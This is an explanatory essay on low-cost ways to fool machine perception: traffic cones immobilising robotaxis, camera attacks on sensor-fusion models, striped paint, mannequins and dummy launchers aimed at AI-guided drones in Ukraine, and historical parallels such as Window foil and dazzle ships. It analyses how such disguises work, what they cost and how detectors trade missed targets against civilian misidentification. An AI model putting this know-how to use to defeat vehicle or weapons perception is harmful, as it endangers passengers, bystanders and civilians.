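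The system also has to give a second sensor enough weight to correct errors from the first. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar. Even moderate disturbances to the camera seriously degraded the models' output, while disturbances to the radar had much smaller effects. The better of the two object detectors lost a quarter of its accuracy when the camera picture was badly blurred, but only about 3% when 70% of the radar points were removed. In one model that estimates distances, the same blurring raised the average error fivefold, while removing the radar points raised it by 3%.

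The radar attacks had a small effect and the camera attacks a large one because these models rely mainly on the camera and use radar mostly to refine what the camera has found. A model that performs almost as well without most of its radar data is unlikely to get much help from radar when the camera fails. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fusion doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, and that the software should estimate how reliable each sensor is at any given moment. They altered recorded data, disturbed one sensor at a time and left out LiDAR, so the size of the effect on a complete robotaxi is unknown.

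Heavy blur is easy to notice. Software that recognises that a camera is useless can slow the car down or pull it over, which prevents the crash but still lets the opponent stop the vehicle.

### Making a cautious machine stop

Several designs that make a vehicle less likely to miss something also make it easier for an opponent to stop. A car that stores every sign it detects, however briefly, will also store false ones. If it brakes whenever either of its sensors detects an obstacle, it will brake more often for obstacles that aren't there. If it stops when its detections are uncertain, an opponent can stop it by creating that uncertainty. An opponent who only wants to stop the vehicle doesn't have to fool it throughout its approach or understand how its detector works.

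In July 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. California's regulator was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could run driverless taxis throughout the city at all hours, and the group objected that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. In its video, according to Fortune (2023), the group said that cones are everywhere and that anyone could join in, provided the car was empty. A report by the American public broadcaster NPR, carried by LAist as *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, describes two masked people putting a cone on a driverless car, which began flashing its orange lights and stayed where it was. KQED quotes an organiser who enjoyed the contrast between billions of dollars of investment and a car "just being disabled by a common traffic cone".

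Neither company told NPR why a cone had this effect. The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have treated it as a sign of roadworks or of something wrong with the car. If the software recognised the cone, the perception system worked, because it correctly identified a real object. But the cone didn't have its usual meaning, and better detection wouldn't solve that problem because the car would have to work out why the cone was there.

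The activists spent almost nothing on equipment, but they stopped few cars for the time they put in. A reporter from the local news site Mission Local watched them stop one Waymo and one Cruise in 45 minutes, and the group said that company staff could arrive within ten minutes to free a car. LAist reports that Waymo then had about 100 cars on the road and Cruise had up to 300 at night. Stopping two cars for ten minutes each would remove about 0.1% of the driving time available to fleets of that size over 45 minutes.

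The cones didn't stop the regulator from approving the expansion, by three votes to one. The state's motor vehicle department did make Cruise halve the number of cars it was running that summer, but that was after one of them collided with a fire engine. The activists got wide publicity, which may have mattered more to them than the lost minutes did to the companies.

#### The Denver incidents

Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) describes a more persistent man in Denver, who boxes the cars in, pelts them with eggs and leaves. His car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for a competing ride service, so he may have a grudge. The incidents began in September 2026, when Waymo started driverless rides in the city.

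Much of the method for trapping Waymos described in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) has nothing to do with perception. The man first pulls his Toyota in front of the Waymo, which would stop a human driver too. The cones then keep the car there because its software treats them as marking a closed area. A human driver would get out and move them, or just drive around them.

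By Waymo's account, seven incidents in October cost it about $2,000, or just under $300 each. If the man spends $5 on eggs each time, the company loses nearly 60 times what he pays, leaving out his time and fuel. This figure measures damage rather than the price of stopping him, so it isn't a cost ratio as defined earlier. At the same rate, 30 incidents would have cost Waymo less than $9,000. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* puts the fleet's driving at four million miles a week. A company of that size has little financial reason to redesign anything for $9,000, so such a lopsided exchange can go on for months without threatening the business.

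Waymo's repair bill doesn't include the harm a stopped car does to other people. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports on a passenger left helpless inside a Waymo while vandals attacked it. A cautious stop is much less safe when the danger is outside the car and the person inside can't drive away. The same article says that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state about Waymos making the holiday traffic worse. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency services. The traffic and emergency-service disruptions didn't require an attack on the cars, which suggests that an opponent who wanted to block a street would be exploiting an existing weakness.

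#### Too much caution and too little

Waymo could make its cars react less to cones, but they sometimes react too little already. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) describes a ride that entered roadworks on Highway 101. The passenger said that the car went through the cones and then sped up, and that police followed it.

Having cars ignore closures that seem fake is a poor trade, because almost every cone on the road is genuine. Suppose Waymo's cars encounter one set of cones every 100 miles, an invented figure. At four million miles a week, they would encounter 40,000 sets. If the rule wrongly dismissed one real closure in 1,000, it would send 40 cars a week into roadworks to prevent about three incidents a week in Denver. Even if pranks were ten times as common across all of Waymo's cities, most owners would rather tolerate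 them.

The cheaper responses lie outside the perception system. Staff can free the car, as they did in San Francisco. Legal penalties could also make the prank expensive, but so far they haven't. The Denver district attorney's office told the *Denver Post* that it didn't believe a crime had been committed, because there was no damage. It has since begun collecting evidence of damage and plans to work with the city attorney on a way to stop the man. A fine of a few hundred dollars would raise his cost per incident far more than any change to the cars' software, but drone units have no such legal remedy against a crew that paints its truck.

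## Camouflage and decoys against AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Early in the full-scale war, pilots watching live video steered small attack drones all the way to their targets, so painting a truck to confuse a drone's software would have been pointless. It was easier to jam the drone's radio link, and both armies did so on a large scale. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026, republished from France 24) that better jamming pushed developers towards drones that could finish an attack without a link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates this effort to mid-2023 or earlier. Russia's Lancet drone was the first to use the technology, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024.

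Drones missed because of signal delays and terrain as well as jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports delays of two to three seconds between pilot and drone. A truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut it off. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lost control just before reaching the target.

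### The last stretch of flight

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how its software takes over flying a drone from the pilot. The pilot finds a moving truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. If the pilot flips the switch before the drone comes within the jammer's range, losing the link afterwards matters much less.

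A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a newer version at a test site. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use this drone, which steers itself for the last 500 metres. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself.

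Once the pilot has chosen a truck, the tracking software mainly has to locate the same object in the next frame, and it can do much of that without classifying the object as a truck. Bold stripes might even make tracking easier by adding strong edges for the software to follow. But software that searches a road for trucks on its own depends on how closely each vehicle resembles its training images. Unfamiliar paint should therefore protect a vehicle mainly while the software is still searching for targets.

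Trackers also fail when the opponent has done nothing to fool them. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If the vehicle had been painted with stripes, someone would probably have attributed the miss to the paint.

### What the software costs and how much it helps

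The Fourth Law's module consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. According to CSIS, this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine.

With an invented price of $500 for a plain drone, and hit rates in the middle of those ranges, each hit costs about $3,300 without the module:

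$$\frac{500}{0.15} \approx 3{,}333 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{500+100}{0.75} = 800$$

Adding a $100 guidance module to a drone cuts the cost per hit by three-quarters. Camouflage would have to lower the guided drone's hit rate from 75% to 18% before a drone without the module cost the same per hit. Even if striped trucks escaped one attack in three, the module would still be worth buying for Ukraine.

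The hit rates are less certain than this arithmetic because they come from interviews rather than trials. Several people in the Ukrainian armed forces and industry agreed on them, but some interviewees make drones or guidance systems. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so for them the gain would be closer to a doubling. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a reasonable distance of the chosen point, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

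A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War, who had tested such drones for almost two years, was much more pessimistic in May 2025, saying that the technology was still "raw", had trouble with moving targets and couldn't recognise anything at 500 metres. NPR's demonstration suggests that it has improved since then, but one successful flight in front of a reporter can't establish a hit rate. CSIS's figures are at least 18 months old, and nobody appears to have published comparable ones for 2026.

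Both armies also fly drones that avoid radio jamming without machine vision, because the pilot's commands travel through a trailing fibre-optic cable. In June 2025 the institute found that both sides were expanding their use of these drones because machine vision was taking too long to mature. Stripes meant to confuse machine vision don't stop a human pilot from recognising a truck, and they make it easier to notice.

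### Who picks the target

Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) broadly supports Brave1's assurance about human control, reporting in July that every drone still needed at least one human operator. Cheap attack drones usually can't find targets on their own because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short, so more expensive scout drones do it for them.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in 2024 Ukraine sent ten drones to the front that could select and kill targets without human approval. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* repeats his account that they hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", which the Ukrainians worked out by sending piloted drones to look afterwards. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and officially fields no such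 weapons. Even if the account is right, nobody knows what else the drones hit.

A Russian Molniya drone killed three people when it struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its own target with AI. Wreckage is probably better evidence of the drone's capabilities than of whether AI or an operator chose the target on that flight, but it does suggest that Russia is using such software.

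For now, camouflage designed to fool software is of limited use, because many drones send video to a person who checks it before the attack and can recognise a truck in almost any colour.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia has tried several disguises that might fool a drone's software, but nobody appears to have published measurements of how well any of them works. The public evidence consists of photographs, statements about intent, and experts' inferences from how trained models behave.

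Maurin, who makes decoys for a living and would benefit from good results, calls an effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He did observe a human reaction in January 2025, when he made a fake radio call from the Pokrovsk command post, pretending to be in a trench. His unit didn't know which side held the trench. Two minutes later, through a drone's thermal camera, the unit saw two Russian soldiers come out to check, apparently with a prisoner.

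Russia began with tyres, which satellite images showed on the wings and fuselages of its bombers from about August 2023. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, says his publication, TWZ, was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare their camera images with a stored image of the target. Russian warships in Crimea received unusual shading in the same period, apparently for the same purpose.

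In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a plane with tyres on it as an example of something many computer-vision models struggle to identify. Newdick treats this as confirmation of his publication's theory. Moore was in a position to know, so her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse such models, but she gave no figures and did not describe any missile that missed. Her remark also does not establish what Russian commanders intended.

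The old tyres cost next to nothing, though somebody has to put them on and take them off before each flight. Their value depends on how the weapon finds the aircraft. A missile that flies to a set of coordinates can hit a parked bomber without recognising it. CSIS also found that the Lyutyi, one of Ukraine's most successful long-range drones, was mainly under manual control in its final approach. Tyres should be most useful against a weapon that has to identify the aircraft by itself at the end of a long flight.

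### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, Russian military channels began posting photographs of KAMAZ and Ural trucks painted in black and white. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a 30 May report of one such truck. Newdick identified two designs, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls, both extending over the wheels.

Russian crews had good reason to try camouflage, because Ukraine was attacking trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet drone, which reportedly costs $6,000. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites a count of more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May.

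The evidence that this paint was meant to fool machine vision is stronger than the evidence for the tyres, because it comes from the Russian side. Several pro-Russian military bloggers said this was the paint's purpose, and www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a Russian news item, specifically mentions the Hornet's optical systems. However, the bloggers don't speak for the army, and some of them doubted that the paint would work.

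#### Why the paint might work

Geert De Cubber, a Belgian specialist in autonomous systems, told RFE/RL that stripes missing from the drone's database "would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector". Todd Humphreys gave the same reason when he called the trucks out of distribution. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory at his university, UT Austin, explains that models often rely on very specific features to recognise an object, a weakness researchers call brittleness. These inferences are sound given how detectors learn, but neither man had tested the Hornet's software, and the effect could range from a slight drop in confidence to a missed truck.

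The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle camouflage in 1917 to make it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading, though the crew still knew they were looking at a ship. The name can be misleading when applied to trucks, because their camouflage has to keep a drone's software from detecting them, or at least lower its confidence enough that it doesn't flag them.

#### Why it might not

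Many Ukrainian drones reportedly carry thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, told France 24 that stripes would offer very little protection if the drone relied mainly on heat, because the engine is just as hot under any paint. Newdick makes a similar point about infrared, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of RUSI is more cautious, since the paint might reduce the truck's heat signature or be used with thermal camouflage.

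Two Majors, a Russian military channel, wrote that stripes could help only if the truck were driving in a herd of zebras. According to Charter 97, the channel had tried the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which identified both the truck and the camouflage. This test is weak evidence about drones, because the chatbots run in data centres, and Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that the AI on his drones is very different and uses simple tools to recognise images.

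Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, was dismissive too. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), he promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He may well be right that the vehicles are still easy to hit, especially if his pilots choose targets by eye. But he gave no numbers, and a commander would be unlikely to say publicly that the paint was working.

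Videos of burning striped trucks wouldn't show whether the paint works. If the paint lowered a drone's hit rate from 75% to 60%, it would take about 150 attacks on striped trucks and 150 on plain ones to detect the difference reliably. Counting attacks would also leave out the trucks that the software never flagged, which are the ones the paint is meant to save.

#### Why crews would use it anyway

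Marijan calls the stripes a relatively quick and low-cost tool, and nobody seems to have published a price. If painting a truck cost $200 and the truck and its load were worth $50,000 (both figures are invented), the paint would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing the truck by at least 0.4 percentage points over its useful life. A crew could reasonably paint its truck without much confidence that the paint works, so its use by Russian units is weak evidence that it does.

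The paint could also make a truck easier to spot, because stripes are far more conspicuous to people than plain green. Newdick thinks the scheme is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera. If, for example, stripes made software 30 percentage points less likely to spot a truck and a person 10 points more likely, they would help only when software did more than a quarter of the searching. Software's share may well have been below that in June 2026, but it is likely to rise.

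#### The reply and the school bus

Humphreys expects retraining to make any one paint scheme ineffective before long, and the swirls may already have been a second design. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", without giving details.

Newdick suggests that drones could be retrained to hunt for the striped paint. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck, so a retrained drone could treat any stripes it found as hostile. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

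Ukraine could instead train the detector to ignore paint and detect anything shaped roughly like a truck. This would defeat many paint designs at once, but it would risk the error De Cubber warns about, in which a model trained on military buses generalises to school buses. Hornets search for targets on roads that carry both civilian and military traffic, and many civilian lorries are shaped much like army trucks.

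In a hypothetical example, 100 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military. A narrow detector flags 60 of them and 1% of the civilian vehicles, so nine of its 69 alerts are wrong. A looser detector flags 90 of the military vehicles but also 10% of the civilian ones, so half of its 180 alerts are wrong. The looser detector finds 30 more military vehicles but also marks 81 more civilian vehicles as targets.

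False detections mostly waste time if a person checks every alert, but they can kill people if the drone attacks by itself. So the less a human is involved, the more narrowly the detector has to define a target, and the easier it becomes to fool with paint. An army that doesn't care about civilian deaths can avoid this constraint, which gives it an advantage even if its software is no better.

### Mannequins and dummy launchers

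If stripes on a truck work at all, they work by making it look unlike anything in the training images, whereas a dummy has to resemble those images as closely as possible.

*Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Russia was placing mannequins in trenches. The article is unclear about how the mannequins relate to machine vision. Its headline names Ukrainian drones as the target, but its summary warns that "Russian AI systems" could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. The summary may contain a slip, but either way the article describes a possible mistake and reports no actual case.

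Mannequins are cheap, though no price seems to be public, and Russia gains financially whenever Ukraine spends a drone on one that costs less than the drone. A mannequin should fool an ordinary camera more easily than a thermal one. The soldiers Maurin's unit watched at Pokrovsk appeared as white shapes because they were warm, and an unheated mannequin would not appear that way. A patient operator might also notice that a mannequin never moves, but a detector that processes each frame separately would not.

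The dummy launcher is better documented. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described footage from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade of a mock-up of the Kozerog, a mobile launcher. Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesman, said Russian crews leave such dummies in view and hide the real weapon nearby under much better camouflage. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian operators search for the source and find the dummy first. Falin also described a wrecked tank that the Russians had disguised as the one that had been firing.

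The brigade describes this as a way to mislead people and doesn't mention machine vision. The trick depends on an operator who knows that something has just fired, expects to find a weapon and stops looking after finding one. Software that logged every launcher-shaped object in view wouldn't stop at the first, but it could still report the dummy with high confidence and miss the hidden weapon.

The footage shows that Ukrainian soldiers recognised at least one dummy, but not how often dummies fool them. A crew that destroys a dummy without realising it will report a destroyed launcher, so the publicly known decoys are mostly ones that failed. The real success rate could be much higher than these examples suggest.

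The cost of the Kozerog mock-up isn't public either. Maurin proposes judging a decoy by whether the other side spends more attacking it than it cost, and by whether it gives its user freedom to act. The second test may matter more here, because a dummy that keeps Ukrainian drones busy while the real launcher fires again is useful even if nobody shoots at it.

### Does AI see through disguises?

In contrast to much of the above, CSIS states in its summary that AI-powered recognition "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye". The software isn't subject to fatigue and can pick up small differences that people miss. In combat, it can now lock on to a target from about a kilometre away, up from 300 metres, and in good conditions it can do so from up to two kilometres.

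But the same paper lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing challenges for automatic recognition. It says that they confound algorithms as well as human operators, and that current systems have difficulty tracking camouflaged targets. It reports no test comparing software and people on the same disguised equipment, so its optimistic claim is an inference, like the experts' view that stripes will confuse a detector.

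Some disguises may work better against people and others against AI models. A tank under a net in grainy footage is hard for a tired analyst to spot, but a model trained on hundreds of netted tanks may well do better. An analyst can easily spot a truck painted in zebra stripes, while a model might miss it because it has not been trained on any. If so, Ukraine gets the most from using both kinds of disguise. A single disguise that defeated both analyst and model would need to hide the truck from people and also differ from the model's training images. Ordinary netting in a new form might come closer to that than bright paint.

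According to CSIS, the Avengers team at Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate set of images for testing models. For a model meant to find a particular Russian tank, the set includes that tank in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. The model's scores on those images would show how much each disguise reduces its accuracy, but the ministry has obvious reasons not to publish them.

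Such a test covers only disguises that someone has already photographed, so a model that passed it in April 2026 could still miss a striped truck in June. But Ukrainian companies collect some of their training images from social media, so the Russian bloggers who posted images of the first striped trucks may have helped Ukraine to recognise later ones.

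## How long a cheap countermeasure keeps working

A countermeasure's lifetime is the time from its first use until an effective reply is widely in service. For the stripes on a Russian truck, the lifetime ends when most of the drones hunting it can recognise it again. The owner has to notice the problem, find a reply and distribute it, so the lifetime has three parts:

$$L = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{reply}} + T_{\text{distribute}}$$

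A cheap countermeasure keeps working until the owner of the targeted system notices it, develops a fix and distributes that fix. An owner notices a jammed receiver within seconds but may never learn that its drones failed to flag a truck. Developing a fix may take an afternoon or years of research. Software fixes can be distributed quickly, but anything that a mechanic has to install takes much longer.

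A countermeasure's low price can be misleading if it soon stops working and has to be replaced. In an invented example, a paint scheme costs $200 per truck and works for 20 days, while a fitted cover costs $1,200 and works for 300. The paint costs $10 per day of protection and the cover $4. If the owner of the perception system learns to adapt 15 days sooner, the paint works for only five days and costs $40 per day, while the cover works for 285 days and costs $4.21 per day. Faster adaptation therefore raises the daily cost most for countermeasures that were already short-lived. The paint is still the better purchase for a crew making only one dangerous journey, because it costs $1,000 less than the cover.

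### Foil against German radar

In July 1943 British bombers began dropping strips of metallised paper, code-named Window, to confuse the radar that guided Germany's night fighters, searchlights and anti-aircraft guns. Germany was the radar's owner and Britain the opponent, although Britain was doing the bombing. A strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects the radar's signal, so a drifting cloud of strips looks like many aircraft. The radars on the ground and in the fighters used similar wavelengths, so the same strips confused both.

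The German system was especially vulnerable because it handled bombers one at a time. Each fighter patrolled its own box of sky, and a controller on the ground used radar to guide it towards a single bomber. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by an RAF officer, puts the first night's total at 92 million strips, which produced echoes like those of 11,000 bombers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007), a crew member in each bomber pushed the strips down a chute by hand, one bundle a minute.

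#### Sixteen months in reserve

Window was ready by early 1942, and Britain's chiefs of staff approved it that April. They withdrew permission after Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, pointed out that it would also affect radar carried by fighters, including British ones. Arthur Harris, who led the bomber force, later said the main reason for the delay was fear that Germany would use Window in return.

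Secrecy was of little use by then, because in October 1942 British intelligence considered it certain that the Germans understood the principle. Germany had tested its own version that year, and O'Dell writes that the results horrified Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. He banned further experiments in case the British found out. The ban covered even defenses against it, so it also stopped Germany from preparing for the British to use the idea.

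By 1943 Britain had much more to gain from Window than Germany did. Between 1 April and 14 July, Britain lost 858 bombers, and Germany apparently lost 27. The chiefs of staff calculated that Window would have saved 286 of the British aircraft and their crews, exactly a third, which assumes that it would have worked equally well for all three and a half months. It probably would not have, because the Germans adapted quickly once Britain used it. Britain also gained something from the delay, which it used to modify its own radars to limit the effect of foil. Even so, sixteen months was probably far too long to wait, since the German bomber force was by then too weak to retaliate on any significant scale.

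#### The first raids and the German replies

On the night of 24–25 July, Britain lost 12 of the 791 bombers it sent to Hamburg, or 1.5%. Earlier raids on the city had lost about 6%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and at that rate Britain would have lost about 47 bombers. Searchlights swung aimlessly, and British listeners heard the German controllers panic. The raids that Window protected killed more than 40,000 people in Hamburg, most of them in a firestorm three nights later.

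The Germans worked out what was happening by the second night, during a raid on Essen. On the next Hamburg raid, their controllers stopped guiding fighters to individual bombers and broadcast the course and height of the whole formation instead. Window's foil helped them do this by marking the bombers' route. Single-engined fighters also began using a method called Wild Boar, hunting by eye over the target, where fires and searchlights lit up the bombers. Its successor, Tame Boar, sent twin-engined fighters into the bomber stream along its entire route. Germany first used Tame Boar in strength on 17 August, 24 days after Window's first use.

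A German radar operator who flew over Berlin on 23 August said, "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." His crew saw about 20 bombers in a short time and shot down two, according to *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of an official history from the Government of Canada.

| Night of (1943) | Days since first use | Target | Bombers sent | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
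| 24 July | 0 | Hamburg | 791 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | 3 | Hamburg | 787 | 2.2% |
| 29 July | 5 | Hamburg | 777 | 3.6% |
| 30 July | 6 | Remscheid | 273 | 5.5% |
| 2 August | 9 | Hamburg | 740 | 4.1% |
| 17 August | 24 | Peenemünde | 597 | 6.7% |
| 23 August | 30 | Berlin | 727 | 7.7% |
| 31 August | 38 | Berlin | 622 | 7.6% |
| 3 September | 41 | Berlin | 320 | 6.3% |

Britain lost 125 of 1,669 bombers, or 7.5%, in the three Berlin raids (another count gives 123). O'Dell cites RAF studies that found losses of 7% would make a bomber force ineffective. A crew had to survive about 30 flights to complete a tour. Its chance of doing so would be 64% at the loss rate of the first Window raid, but 10% at the rate over Berlin. According to the Australian War Memorial's *Battle of Berlin*, Bomber Command then postponed the offensive to wait for longer nights and new equipment.

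#### What else changed between Hamburg and Berlin

The targets were very different, so the table alone doesn't show that Window stopped working within six weeks. Hamburg is near the coast, and bombers could approach it over the North Sea. Berlin had much stronger defences and lies much deeper inside Germany, which gave the fighters more time to find the bombers. The Peenemünde raid took place in bright moonlight, which was ideal for hunting by eye. A thunderstorm brought down at least four of the 30 bombers lost on the last Hamburg raid.

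Window also protected only bombers that stayed inside the cloud of foil. At Remscheid, eight of the 15 aircraft lost were Stirlings, a slower type that had fallen behind. The Government of Canada's history reports that stragglers again suffered most on the second Berlin raid, and that 16% of the Stirlings failed to return. Britain sent no Stirlings on the third raid, which may be why losses fell.

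Averages over longer periods avoid some of these problems. In the four months before Window, Britain lost 4.7% of the bombers it sent on major raids against Germany, mostly to the nearby Ruhr. In the four months after Window was introduced, it lost 4.1%, although many of the flights were longer. The loss rate fell by about an eighth, much less than the third the chiefs of staff had expected. Window's real effect may have been larger, because German fighters were becoming more numerous and more skilful, so losses would probably have risen without it.

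#### Several lifetimes for one countermeasure

Window lost its effect on different parts of the German defences at different times. It stopped controllers from guiding fighters to individual bombers, but the Germans got around this in about a month by changing tactics. The fighters' own radars needed new hardware. The SN-2 radar used frequencies that the foil didn't affect, and O'Dell reports that most night fighters carried it by early 1944, about six months after Window's first use.

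Window was probably still protecting bombers from German guns in March 1944, seven months after fighter crews had largely overcome it. Germany had doubled its heavy anti-aircraft batteries, but O'Dell found that the number of bombers they shot down barely rose in late 1943. Fighters were then destroying 2.7 bombers for every one that the guns hit. On 24 March, very strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers, and radar-guided guns reportedly shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost. The wind may also have carried crews over guns they would normally have avoided, so the scattering of the foil may not fully explain those losses.

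German engineers also learned to home in on signals from the bombers' own equipment. Many British crews left their navigation radar on for the whole flight, and from November 1943 some German fighters carried a receiver that could detect it from up to 60 miles away. These fighters could find the bombers without having to distinguish them from foil. Average bomber losses over Germany reached 6.3% in January 1944.

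### Dazzle painting at sea

Window had an obvious effect on its first night, but Britain never established whether dazzle patterns worked, even though it painted them on more than 4,000 merchant ships from 1917. The patterns were meant to disguise a ship's heading. A torpedo takes a minute or more to arrive, so a submarine's captain has to use the heading to predict where the ship will be.

British figures from 1918 leave it unclear whether dazzle paint protected ships. Submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of the ships' voyages and plain ships on 1.12%. Among ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the dazzle-painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. The paint may have made ships easier to see but harder to hit in a vital spot. However, the painted ships were also larger (38% were over 5,000 tons, compared with 13% of the plain ships), and size alone could explain both differences.

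The two navies that had used dazzle most drew opposite conclusions about whether it worked. According to Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, the British found no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy. The Americans celebrated that submarines had sunk only 1% of their painted ships, but didn't compare this with the share of unpainted ships sunk.

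#### A student's experiment, reanalysed

In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at MIT, ran what seems to have been the first experiment to measure the effect. He showed painted model ships to observers through a periscope and asked them to set a dial to each ship's heading. He reported errors of up to about 60 degrees, which would have ruined almost any torpedo attack.

Meese and Strong, two vision researchers at Aston University, reanalysed his data and ran a new control experiment using edited versions of his pictures. They found that the paint shifted the perceived heading by only about 7 degrees. A much larger error, of roughly 19 to 23 degrees, arose because people tend to see a ship as travelling more nearly along the horizon than it really is, however it is painted. Depending on the ship's true heading, the paint could add to this error or partly cancel it.

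Their estimate agrees with the only other such experiment, *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell and colleagues, 2024), which used computer displays. In that experiment, the horizon effect typically cancelled the paint's benefit. The horizon effect influenced people with more sailing experience less, and the paint misled them more, so dazzle might have worked better on a veteran captain than on a student. Abertay University's *Abertay and Aston academics reassess the effectiveness of warship camouflage* adds that, in simulated torpedo attacks, the paint mainly helped fast, distant ships.

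Simple geometry suggests why speed and distance matter. If a ship travels a distance $d$ while the torpedo is running, an error of $\theta$ in its heading puts it this far from where the captain expects:

$$2d\sin(\theta/2)$$

For a ship that covers 300 metres in that time, a 7-degree error comes to 37 metres. Cargo ships of the period were about 76 to 122 metres long, so a torpedo aimed at the middle could well still hit. If the ship's speed or the running time doubled, the error would be 73 metres and a miss would be much more likely.

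Meese and Strong leave open whether dazzle had other benefits, such as making captains' estimates less consistent, so it is impossible to calculate how long it worked. Dazzle remained in use until the end of the war, but an ineffective countermeasure can stay in service indefinitely because the enemy has no reason to respond to it. Likewise, the length of time Russia uses striped trucks does not show whether the stripes work.

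### Retraining drones and updating cars

Ukraine has far more data for responding to countermeasures than any air force had in 1943. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that the country collected about 228 years, or two million hours, of drone video during 2024 alone. Ukraine is using the footage to train models that recognise Russian vehicles and positions. But none of that video shows the striped trucks, so training models to recognise them depends on how quickly someone can collect and label new pictures.

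Neither army appears to have published how long it takes to retrain a model and get it onto drones at the front, so it is unknown how long the stripes keep working. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, June 2026) summarises a statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that its drones distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Paint mostly changes how a surface looks, so a detector that gave enough weight to shape and heat might recognise a striped truck without retraining. However, the ministry was describing decoys rather than stripes, and it gave no error rates.

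Updates reach single-use weapons differently. If a unit holds a hypothetical 30 days' supply of drones and can't update them, a new AI model installed at the factory takes a month to replace the old one. A unit that can load new software itself could finish in a day or two. In both cases, Ukraine avoids the work Germany had to do to fit new radars to hundreds of fighters.

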